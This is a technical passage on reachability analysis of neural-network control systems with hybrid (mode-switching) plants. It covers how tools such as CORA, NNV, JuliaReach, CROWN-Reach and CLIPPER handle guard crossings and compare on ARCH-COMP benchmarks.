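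$$1 + 0.5\,\bigl(0.2 - (1 - x(0))\bigr) = 0.6 + 0.5\,x(0).$$

The true set at the next sampling instant is therefore $[1.05, 1.075]$.

An analysis that tests the mode only at sampling instants computes the cart's motion at speed 1 for the whole period, because the cart starts on smooth ground. It returns $[1.10, 1.15]$, which contains none of the true states. This is worse than a loose enclosure because it can produce a false proof. If the cart must be past 1.09 at the end of the period, the analysis would confirm this, although no true state is past 1.09.

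Testing the mode more often reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With a test every 0.01 seconds, the analysis can still keep a cart at the wrong speed for up to 0.01 seconds, which puts it up to 0.005 too far ahead. Conservative linearization can't cover the change of speed, because it needs a plant with second derivatives and this plant's speed has a step at $x = 1$.

An analysis can also mishandle the hold. To compensate for the rough ground, suppose the network's output is 0 up to $x = 0.96$, rises linearly to 0.5 at $x = 1$ and stays there, which takes two ReLU neurons. Every starting state lies below 0.96, so the control is 0 for the first period, and the true set is still $[1.05, 1.075]$. An analysis that evaluated the network again at the crossing would get $u = 0.5$ and a speed of 1 on the rough ground. It would return $[1.10, 1.15]$ and again miss every true state, even though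 it found the crossing correctly.

### How CORA computes a jump

Within a mode, CORA uses its ordinary methods for continuous plants. The procedure around a jump is as follows, with numbers for the cart and an integration step of 0.04 seconds:

1. Compute time-interval sets in the current mode. The first four are $[0.90, 0.99]$, $[0.94, 1.03]$, $[0.98, 1.07]$ and $[1.02, 1.11]$.
2. Find the sets that meet the guard, $x = 1$. These are the second and third, so every crossing happens between 0.04 and 0.12 seconds.
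3. Enclose the intersection of these sets with the guard. For the cart, it is the single point $x = 1$.
4. Apply the reset, which for the cart changes nothing.
5. Continue from the resulting set with the flow of the new mode.

By default, CORA doesn't cut the sets in the old mode at the edge of the invariant. The third set therefore includes positions up to 1.07, although no real cart is past 1.035 by 0.12 seconds. These unreachable states can cause false alarms in the safety check. The option `intersectInvariant` removes those outside the invariant but requires computing more intersections.

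Althoff and colleagues call the intersection with the guard the most challenging part of the analysis. A zonotope cut by a guard is usually not a zonotope, and several time-interval sets tend to meet the guard one after another. The tool can follow each piece separately, which multiplies the number of sets, or enclose them all in one. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) note that in high dimensions, both the intersection and this union are expensive to compute. CORA offers seven methods:

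| Setting | Method | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| `polytope` | Intersects polytopes with the guard and encloses the corners in boxes | Exact intersection, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension |
| `conZonotope` | Uses zonotopes whose factors satisfy linear equations, then boxes | Intersects without listing corners, but the boxes still add states |
| `zonoGirard` | Bounds the intersection along chosen directions | Only as tight as the directions allow |
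| `hyperplaneMap` | Treats the flow as constant and maps the set onto a flat guard with a formula | Needs neither intersection nor union, but suits flows that change little during the crossing |
| `pancake` | Slows the dynamics near the guard so that a flat set can cross in one step | Often needs no union, but makes a linear flow nonlinear |
| `nondetGuard` | Encloses the sets in boxes first, then intersects | Works well when the plant may jump anywhere in a region, as the thermostat can |
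| `levelSet` | Encloses the intersection in polynomial zonotopes | Handles curved guards |

CORA can align the boxes with the axes, with the main directions of the set, or with the flow, and it can intersect several boxes to get a tighter result. But if the control is one of the coordinates, boxing the set at the guard can lose the dependence between state and control partway through a sampling period, even if the network step preserved it.

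The manual's compatibility table marks `zonoGirard`, `hyperplaneMap` and `pancake` as unsupported for both kinds of guard it lists, polytopic sets and level sets. The table has no entry for flat guards (hyperplanes), and these methods may be meant for those. A user should test the chosen combination before relying on it.

### Uncertain crossing times and a fixed sampling instant

After the jump, the analysis has the cart at $x = 1$ at some time between 0.04 and 0.12 seconds. The next sampling instant is at exactly 0.2 seconds. The cart therefore spends between 0.08 and 0.16 seconds on the rough ground, and its position at the sampling instant lies in

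$$1 + 0.5 \times [0.08,\, 0.16] = [1.04,\, 1.08].$$

This contains the true set $[1.05, 1.075]$. It is wider because the time-interval sets locate the crossing only to within whole integration steps.

To compute the network's input set at 0.2 seconds, the tool has to start from $x = 1$ and include every possible time spent in the new mode. If it assumed that every cart crosses at 0.12 seconds, the latest possible time, it would return only the position 1.04 and miss all the true states. In effect, the network's input comes from a time-interval set rather than a time-point set.

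Combining every possible state after the jump with every possible jump time loses accuracy if the state depends on when the jump happened. Suppose a bouncing ball starts at rest at a height between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, and the next sampling instant is at 0.5 seconds. A ball dropped from higher up lands later and rebounds faster. At 0.5 seconds, the true heights range from 0.089 to 0.201 metres. If the analysis combines every rebound speed with every landing time, the computed range is 0.080 to 0.224 metres, which is 29% wider.

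A clock can preserve this link. The clock is an extra state $\tau$ with $\tau' = 1$ that resets to zero at every sampling instant. The ball's rebound speed is 7.36 times its landing time, so the pairs of speed and time form a line segment, which a zonotope represents exactly. The sampling instant then becomes another guard, $\tau = h$. The clock adds a dimension to the model and another guard intersection in every period, which may add its own error.

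The clock also matters for `pancake`, which slows the dynamics near the guard, so time in the analysis no longer matches physical time. A clock still records physical time only if the method slows it by the same factor as the rest of the plant.

A period may also contain several jumps. In the model, a ball dropped from 1 metre bounces infinitely often within 3.16 seconds, because each flight lasts 75% as long as the one before. A tool that computes one bounce at a time would never reach a sampling instant after that.

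### Sets in more than one mode

Now let the cart start between 0.75 and 0.95, with $u = 0$ for the first period. If it starts below 0.8, it is between 0.95 and 1 at the next sampling instant, still on smooth ground. Otherwise it is between 1 and 1.075, on rough ground. The plant step therefore starts with one set in one mode and ends with two sets, one in each mode.

The tool can't merge the two reachable sets for the next plant step, because they follow different flows. CORA's hybrid automata start in a single mode, and Althoff and colleagues suggest analyzing each starting mode separately if there are several.

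A tool can merge the sets for the network step if the network doesn't receive the mode, but this can make later sets wider. For example, consider the network that raises the control to 0.5 at $x = 1$. For the carts on rough ground, whose set runs from 1 to 1.075, it always outputs 0.5, so they move at speed 1 and end the second period between 1.2 and 1.275. On the other set, from 0.95 to 1, its outputs range from 0 to 0.5. If the tool merges the sets before running the network, it has to allow this whole range for the carts on rough ground too. Their next set then runs from 1.1 to 1.275, more than twice as wide as the true one.

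Keeping the sets separate avoids this, but Jiang notes that their number grows exponentially with the number of jumps, and describes clustering as a compromise. The tool sorts the sets into groups and encloses each group in a single set. In a sampled loop, all the sets in a group must be in the same mode and refer to the same time, unless a clock records the difference.

Over-approximation can also create spurious branches. If the cart starts between 0.70 and 0.79, it ends the period between 0.90 and 0.99 and never reaches the rough ground. An enclosure that is 0.02 too wide on each side reaches 1.01, so the tool has to follow a branch that no real cart takes. The result is still sound, but the extra branch takes time to compute and may reach the unsafe states.

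### NNV's classes for hybrid plants

NNV's `HybridA` class represents hybrid plants by wrapping CORA's hybrid automaton class, and `HybridANNCS` connects such a plant to a network. Tran and colleagues list only linear and nonlinear differential equations as plants in their 2020 feature table. Hybrid automata first appear in the 2023 table in *NNV 2.0*, by Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues.

According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, NNV builds a control system from a network and a file containing either a differential equation or a hybrid automaton. It sets up the plant using HyST, an included program that translates hybrid automata between the formats of different tools.

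The documentation gives little other detail. NNV's user guide describes `HybridA` in one sentence, as a class for switched systems with several modes, guards and jumps. Its one line of example code, `HybridA(nModes, nVars, nInputs, dynamics, ...)`, has an ellipsis where a user would expect the guards and resets. The documentation covers `HybridANNCS` in one row of a table.

Neither NNV's control tutorial nor the evaluation in the 2023 NNV paper includes a hybrid plant. The tutorial covers cruise control, emergency braking and an inverted pendulum. The paper compares NNV with MATLAB's verification toolbox and evaluates it on neural ODEs, recurrent networks and image segmentation. The tool's README lists the same three examples as the tutorial and points to a folder with more, which may include a hybrid plant.

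A user can't tell from the documentation whether the control stays the same across a jump, how the tool matches uncertain crossing times to the next sampling instant, or whether it runs the network separately for each mode. The two-speed cart would be a quick test. With a starting range of 0.90 to 0.95, the set after one period must contain $[1.05, 1.075]$, both for the network that always outputs 0 and for the one that rises to 0.5 at $x = 1$. A wrong result for only the second network would suggest that the tool re-evaluates the control at the jump. A failure with either network would show that the classes are unsound, though passing with both wouldn't prove them sound.

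CORA's class for neural network control systems, `neurNetContrSys`, accepts only continuous plants, so CORA on its own is not a ready-made alternative. A user could write the loop by hand, running one hybrid analysis per control period with a network step in between, but would then have to handle the crossing times and the separate modes.

### Other uses of modes and switching

Verisig, a verification tool from 2019, turns the network itself into a hybrid automaton, even if the plant has only one mode. It relies on the fact that the sigmoid function solves a differential equation. If $z$ is a neuron's input, then $g(t) = \sigma(zt)$ satisfies

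$$g' = z\,g\,(1 - g), \qquad g(0) = 0.5,$$

and at $t = 1$ it equals the neuron's output, $\sigma(z)$. Each layer becomes a mode that runs for one unit of artificial time, during which the plant has to stand still. According to Jiang's summary, a network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons becomes an automaton with $L + 1$ modes and $2N$ states. A tool for hybrid systems can then analyse network and plant as one model. ReLU networks don't fit this scheme, because it needs a smooth activation function.

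In VerticalCAS, an ARCH-COMP benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, the controller uses the previous advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", to choose which of several networks computes the next one. It switches networks only at sampling instants, so the analysis doesn't need to check for crossings between those instants. The analysis may still need to track several advisories at once if different states in the reachable set lead to different advisories.

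Jiang's thesis starts from hybrid plants but removes their guards and invariants before the analysis. This leaves a list of flows, and the network picks one at each sampling instant, so the mode cannot change between samples. The thermostat becomes $x' = -Kx + u$, where $K$ is a constant of the room and $u$ is 0 or 15. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons reads the temperature and the current mode. In tests, it made the same choice as the original automaton 98.4% of the time.

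Following several modes still makes the computed sets less precise. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, simulated temperatures stayed within the limits of 17 and 23°C, but the computed sets fell below 17°C between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds. Jiang's algorithm applies every flow that the network might select to the whole set, not just to the states for which the network would select it. For example, if the room is between 21.5 and 22.5°C with the heater on, the heater should switch off only above 22°C, but the algorithm follows the whole range both with the heater on and with it off.

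Jiang's other example is a reactor that a controller cools with two rods. Without a rod, the temperature obeys $x' = 0.1x - 50$, so its distance from 500°C grows exponentially. The reactor starts between 510 and 520°C, and the controller should insert a rod at 550°C. The hottest starting state reaches 550°C after 9.2 time units and the coolest after 16.1, so for about seven control periods some states need a rod while others don't. The computed sets start to branch at time 10 and soon include temperatures that are too high and too low, although all the simulated trajectories stay safe. Jiang therefore calls the result inconclusive and suggests a shorter time horizon for this plant.

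## How well do the couplings perform on shared benchmarks?

Every year, developers run several of these tools on the same problems in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) presented results on 12 benchmarks, all of which the organisers reused in 2025 and 2026. Each benchmark specifies a plant, one or more trained networks, a set of starting states and a requirement. The largest plants have 12 states, and no network has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons.

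All tools run on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory, so hardware doesn't explain differences in computation time. Each tool's developers choose its settings for each benchmark. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV took part in the 2025 edition. NNV did not take part in 2026. The comparison below leaves out immrax because it analyses continuous feedback instead of a held control.

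### How the tools join network and plant

In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) distinguish tools that compute only ranges of states and controls from tools that compute functions relating later states to the starting state. They warn that computing only ranges can accumulate large errors when the plant is nonlinear or the starting set is large.

A Taylor model can store such a function as a polynomial plus an error interval. For example, if $x$ is within 0.5 of zero, then $\sin x$ lies in $x - x^3/6 + [-0.0003,\ 0.0003]$. The polynomial records how the value depends on $x$, and only the small interval is independent of $x$.

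Of the four remaining tools, NNV (stars and CORA's zonotopes) almost certainly passes states and controls separately. JuliaReach (zonotopes and Taylor models) keeps only the links between state coordinates, while CROWN-Reach (linear bounds and Taylor models) keeps a linear link between state and control. CORA's own entry, based on the method of Kochdumper and colleagues, represents states and controls jointly with polynomial zonotopes. Wang and colleagues still count CORA as a range-only tool because they don't regard a polynomial zonotope as a function of the starting state.

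### Results

The table combines NNV's results from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' report for 2025 with the other tools' results from Sasaki and colleagues' report for 2026. "Parts" is the number of pieces into which a tool divided the starting set, where reported.

| Benchmark | NNV (2025) | CORA (2026) | JuliaReach (2026) | CROWN-Reach (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 26.8 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 2.9 s |
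| Single pendulum | Proved, 99.5 s, 1,400 parts | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 4.1 s, 12 parts | Proved, 0.6 s |
| TORA, ReLU network | Proved, 25.0 s | Proved, 9.0 s | Proved, 65.6 s, 240 parts | Proved, 2.9 s, 12 parts |
| TORA, sigmoid network | Proved, 118.3 s, 384 parts | Proved, 4.7 s | Proved, 0.1 s, no split | Proved, 7.1 s |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh network | Proved, 63.5 s, 768 parts | Proved, 2.4 s | Proved, 0.1 s, no split | Proved, 5.9 s |
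| Quadrotor | Unknown | Proved, 33.4 s | Smaller starting set only, 9.5 s | Proved, 3,466 s, 1,024 parts |
| Cart-pole | Unknown | Smaller starting set only, 227 s | No result | Unknown, 6.5 s |
| Docking | Unknown | Unknown, 95.0 s | Smaller starting set only, 7.5 s | No result |

CROWN-Reach's "unknown" for cart-pole appears in the report under the name "Balancing", which is presumably the same benchmark.

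The cruise control benchmark is now easy because the cars start at least 26.7 metres farther apart than required, compared with 6.3 metres in the 2020 study of NNV.

On the single pendulum, NNV cut the starting set into 35 × 40 boxes, each 0.005 radians by 0.005 radians per second. JuliaReach needed only 3 × 4 boxes. NNV took 24 times as long but analysed 117 times as many boxes, so it spent less time on each, unless it ran more of them in parallel. NNV's sets evidently become too loose unless they start out very small. The lost link between state and control can't fully explain this, because JuliaReach loses it too. However, JuliaReach keeps the links between angle and velocity, which NNV may lose when it converts its sets.

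By contrast, on TORA with the ReLU network, NNV finished in less than half of JuliaReach's time, and the 2025 report mentions no splitting. With the other two networks, NNV needed hundreds of parts, while JuliaReach needed no splitting. In all three cases the plant is the same, and each tool couples it to the network in the same way as before. The type of network probably matters, since stars suit ReLU neurons, but the ReLU case also has a different control period and requirement.

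A joint set doesn't guarantee a proof either. On a double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown" for one of the two controllers. JuliaReach proved the requirement for that controller in 825 seconds with 72 parts, and CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds with 225 parts.

Quadrotor results give some evidence that passing functions between the network and plant analyses helps. Wang and colleagues combined a network verifier from the CROWN family with Flow\*, which encloses solutions of differential equations in Taylor models, but passed only intervals between the two. This combination failed after three control steps on a quadrotor problem. CROWN-Reach uses similar components but passes linear functions, and it completed all 50 control periods of the ARCH-COMP quadrotor. However, it also split the starting set into 1,024 parts, which may explain some of the difference.

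CORA proved the quadrotor requirement about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that some simulated trajectories fell outside CORA's sets for their quadrotor, although a sound enclosure must contain them all. They don't give a cause. Sasaki and colleagues plot CORA's 2026 set together with simulations and mention no such problem.

### Other reasons for the differences in time

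Implementation changes alone can alter run times considerably. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, and the time for TORA with the ReLU network fell from 232 to 66 seconds, with the same 240 boxes on the same hardware. A difference of this size between two tools may therefore have nothing to do with how they couple the network and plant.

The organisers point out that the programming language matters too. CORA and NNV run in MATLAB, JuliaReach runs in Julia, and CROWN-Reach can use a graphics processor for the network. Running time can also be measured differently. Wang and colleagues found that JuliaReach's default set-up timed a second run, after an uncounted warm-up run.

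How a network was trained can affect verification time more than any of this. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Its two controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds for the ordinary one, which it could verify only by repeated splitting.

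ARCH-COMP compares complete tools, each tuned by its own developers. To measure the effect of the coupling, someone would have to run one tool twice with the same network analysis, plant analysis and settings, and change only what passes between the two analyses.

### What splitting buys and what it costs

Splitting the starting set is valid because every starting state lies in at least one part, so proofs for all the parts cover the whole set. Smaller parts reduce both the error from a lost link and the linearization error. They also help the network analysis, because fewer neurons receive inputs of both signs. The parts are independent, so a tool can analyse them in parallel.

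The amount of computation depends on how many coordinates are uncertain at the start. Cutting each of $n$ uncertain coordinates into $m$ pieces gives $m^n$ parts. With 35 pieces per coordinate, two coordinates give 1,225 parts and six give about 1.8 billion.

The quadrotor has six uncertain starting coordinates, three positions and three velocities, each between −0.4 and 0.4. Splitting each range into eight would divide the starting set into 262,144 parts. 1,024 parts were enough for CROWN-Reach, which split each position range into eight and one velocity range into two. The quadrotor's equations of motion don't depend on its north or east position, so splitting those two ranges can help only by narrowing the network's input.

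JuliaReach was too imprecise to prove the requirement for the full starting set. It proved it for a box that runs from −0.004 to 0.004 in each of the six coordinates, a hundredth of the original width. Covering the full set would take $10^{12}$ such boxes, or about 300,000 years of computation at 9.5 seconds per box.

By the same arithmetic, a method that works on slightly wider sets can need far fewer parts. Xie and Alanwar measured the widest starting set for which their analysis succeeded with Taylor polynomials and with Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree. For TORA with smooth networks, the Chebyshev version handled sets up to 1.67 times as wide. In four dimensions, a box 1.67 times as wide in every direction has almost eight times the volume, so a tool might need only an eighth as many parts. For cruise control, the gain in width was just 5%.

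### Cart-pole: many hand-overs and an unstable plant

If the cart-pole benchmark's latency of 0.02 seconds is its control period, its ten seconds include 500 hand-overs between network and plant, compared with 50 for cruise control and 20 for the single pendulum. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency loosens the enclosures and prevents most tools from succeeding.

Small errors at each hand-over can compound into a large one. If each hand-over widens the reachable set by an extra 1%, the set is 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 hand-overs and 145 times as wide after 500. Results for the taxiing aircraft declined similarly as its control frequency rose.

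But the number of hand-overs is probably not the only difficulty. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero, and from eight seconds onward they must stay within 0.001. The tool therefore has to prove that the controller makes the set about 100 times narrower. Without control, the upright pole is very unstable. With the benchmark's parameters, a small tilt obeys approximately

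$$\theta'' = 30.6\,\theta - 0.2\,\theta',$$

so it grows about 230-fold per second and by a factor of more than $10^{18}$ in eight seconds.

If an analysis loses the link between state and control, feedback can't counteract this growth. Near the upright position, the computed set would grow at least as fast as the uncontrolled pole falls, whatever the control frequency, and no practical number of splits could compensate. By contrast, the single pendulum's tilt can grow only about fourfold during the one-second benchmark, which helps explain why tools without the link can handle it.

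CORA, which keeps the link, was the only tool to prove anything about cart-pole, and only for a starting set reduced to 40% of its width in each of the four coordinates, or 2.6% of its volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of this size, three per coordinate, and about five hours if they were run one after another at 227 seconds each. The reports describe no attempt to do this, and boxes further from the centre may be harder to verify.

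### Docking: a requirement with little room

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one, and the network updates its thrust once per second for 40 seconds. This plant is linear and there are only 40 hand-overs, so a high control frequency can't be the problem. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, the only nonlinear one of its kind in the competition. If $s$ is the position relative to the other spacecraft, the speed must satisfy

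$$\|s'\| \le 0.2 + 0.002054\,\|s\|.$$

This explanation is incomplete. CORA's developers report that their reachable set "explodes over time" although the simulations look stable. CORA doesn't use the requirement to compute that set, so the requirement can't cause the growth.

The spacecraft benchmark leaves very little margin. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. In the worst corner of this set, the spacecraft starts at 0.396 metres per second, and the speed limit is 0.403. If the analysis overestimates the thrust along each axis by 0.06 newtons for one second, the 12-kilogram spacecraft appears to break the limit.

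JuliaReach proved the requirement after halving the range of velocities. The highest starting speed is then 0.198 metres per second, which is below the limit at any distance, and the smallest starting margin rises from 0.007 to 0.205. This shows that a tool can check the nonlinear requirement when the margin is large enough, but it gives little evidence about whether a tool can solve the original problem.

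### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, a Stanford University tool described in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), avoids converting between network sets and plant sets by representing the network and the plant over all time steps as one computational graph. It encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between two linear functions, as CROWN does for each neuron, so it can bound the whole graph with one method. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem and bounds each part again (branch-and-bound).

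By default, CLIPPER replaces the reachable set with a box after every step. If a proof fails, it can instead carry linear bounds across several steps, which preserves dependencies between coordinates and across time steps.

CLIPPER can split the set of states at any time step, not just at the start. This is useful when coordinates start with fixed values and spread out later, as the quadrotor's angles do. Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting only at the start with allowing later splits, using 96 parts for each. Allowing later splits reduced the volume of the final set by 27% for a car-like vehicle but took 25% longer. For the attitude control benchmark, it reduced the volume by 40% and took 15% longer.

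CLIPPER can also split on the inputs of individual neurons, but it never did so on these benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the plant, which causes most of the approximation error that affects the bounds. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the vehicle's network had inputs of uncertain sign in the first pass. A better plant enclosure would therefore help this method more than a better network analysis would on these small networks.

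CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from nine of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, which excluded cart-pole, the double pendulum and VerticalCAS. It computed usable sets for ten of the problems. It reported a proof for six of these, and for the other four the requirement doesn't hold in the model used. The results for the quadrotor and docking were inconclusive. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on cruise control, compared with 60 for CORA, but CORA was faster on the vehicle (13 seconds against 79) and on both navigation controllers.

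These results are not directly comparable with those from ARCH-COMP, because CLIPPER analyses a discretized plant. Akinwande and colleagues replaced each differential equation with forward Euler steps, one per control period, and ran the other tools on the same discretized models. They had to modify CROWN-Reach for this, and it failed on cruise control, although it proves the continuous version in 2.9 seconds. CORA took 60 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the competition, but it ran on different hardware. It also used a different limit on the number of generators, because it crashed with the competition's limit.

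Discretization also changes which requirements hold. ARCH-COMP tools prove the requirements for the single pendulum and for TORA's sigmoid and ReLU/tanh networks with continuous plants, but these requirements fail in the Euler models. To see how this can happen, suppose the pendulum starts at 1.175 radians, moving away from upright at 0.2 radians per second, and the controller accelerates it back at a constant 2.2 rad/s². In continuous time, it reaches the limit of 1 radian after half a second. In the Euler model, each new velocity affects the angle one step late, so after ten steps, or half a second, the angle is still 1.0275 radians.

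One of the six reported proofs can't be correct for the model as Akinwande and colleagues describe it. In TORA with the ReLU network, the cart's position $x_1$ must stay between −2 and 2. With the listed step of one second, the Euler model is

$$x_1^{+} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2^{+} = x_2 - x_1 + e, \qquad |e| \le 0.1,$$

where $x_2$ is the cart's velocity and $e$ is the effect of the rotating weight, the only way the controller can influence the cart. After three steps, the position is $2(x_2 - x_1) + 2e_0 + e_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the starting values and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the effects in the first two steps. Since $x_1$ starts at 0.6 or more and $x_2$ at −0.6 or less, this position is at most −2.1, whatever the network does. The code may use a shorter step than the paper lists. With the listed step, every trajectory violates the requirement, while four of the tools in Akinwande and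 colleagues' comparison, besides CLIPPER, also report a proof.
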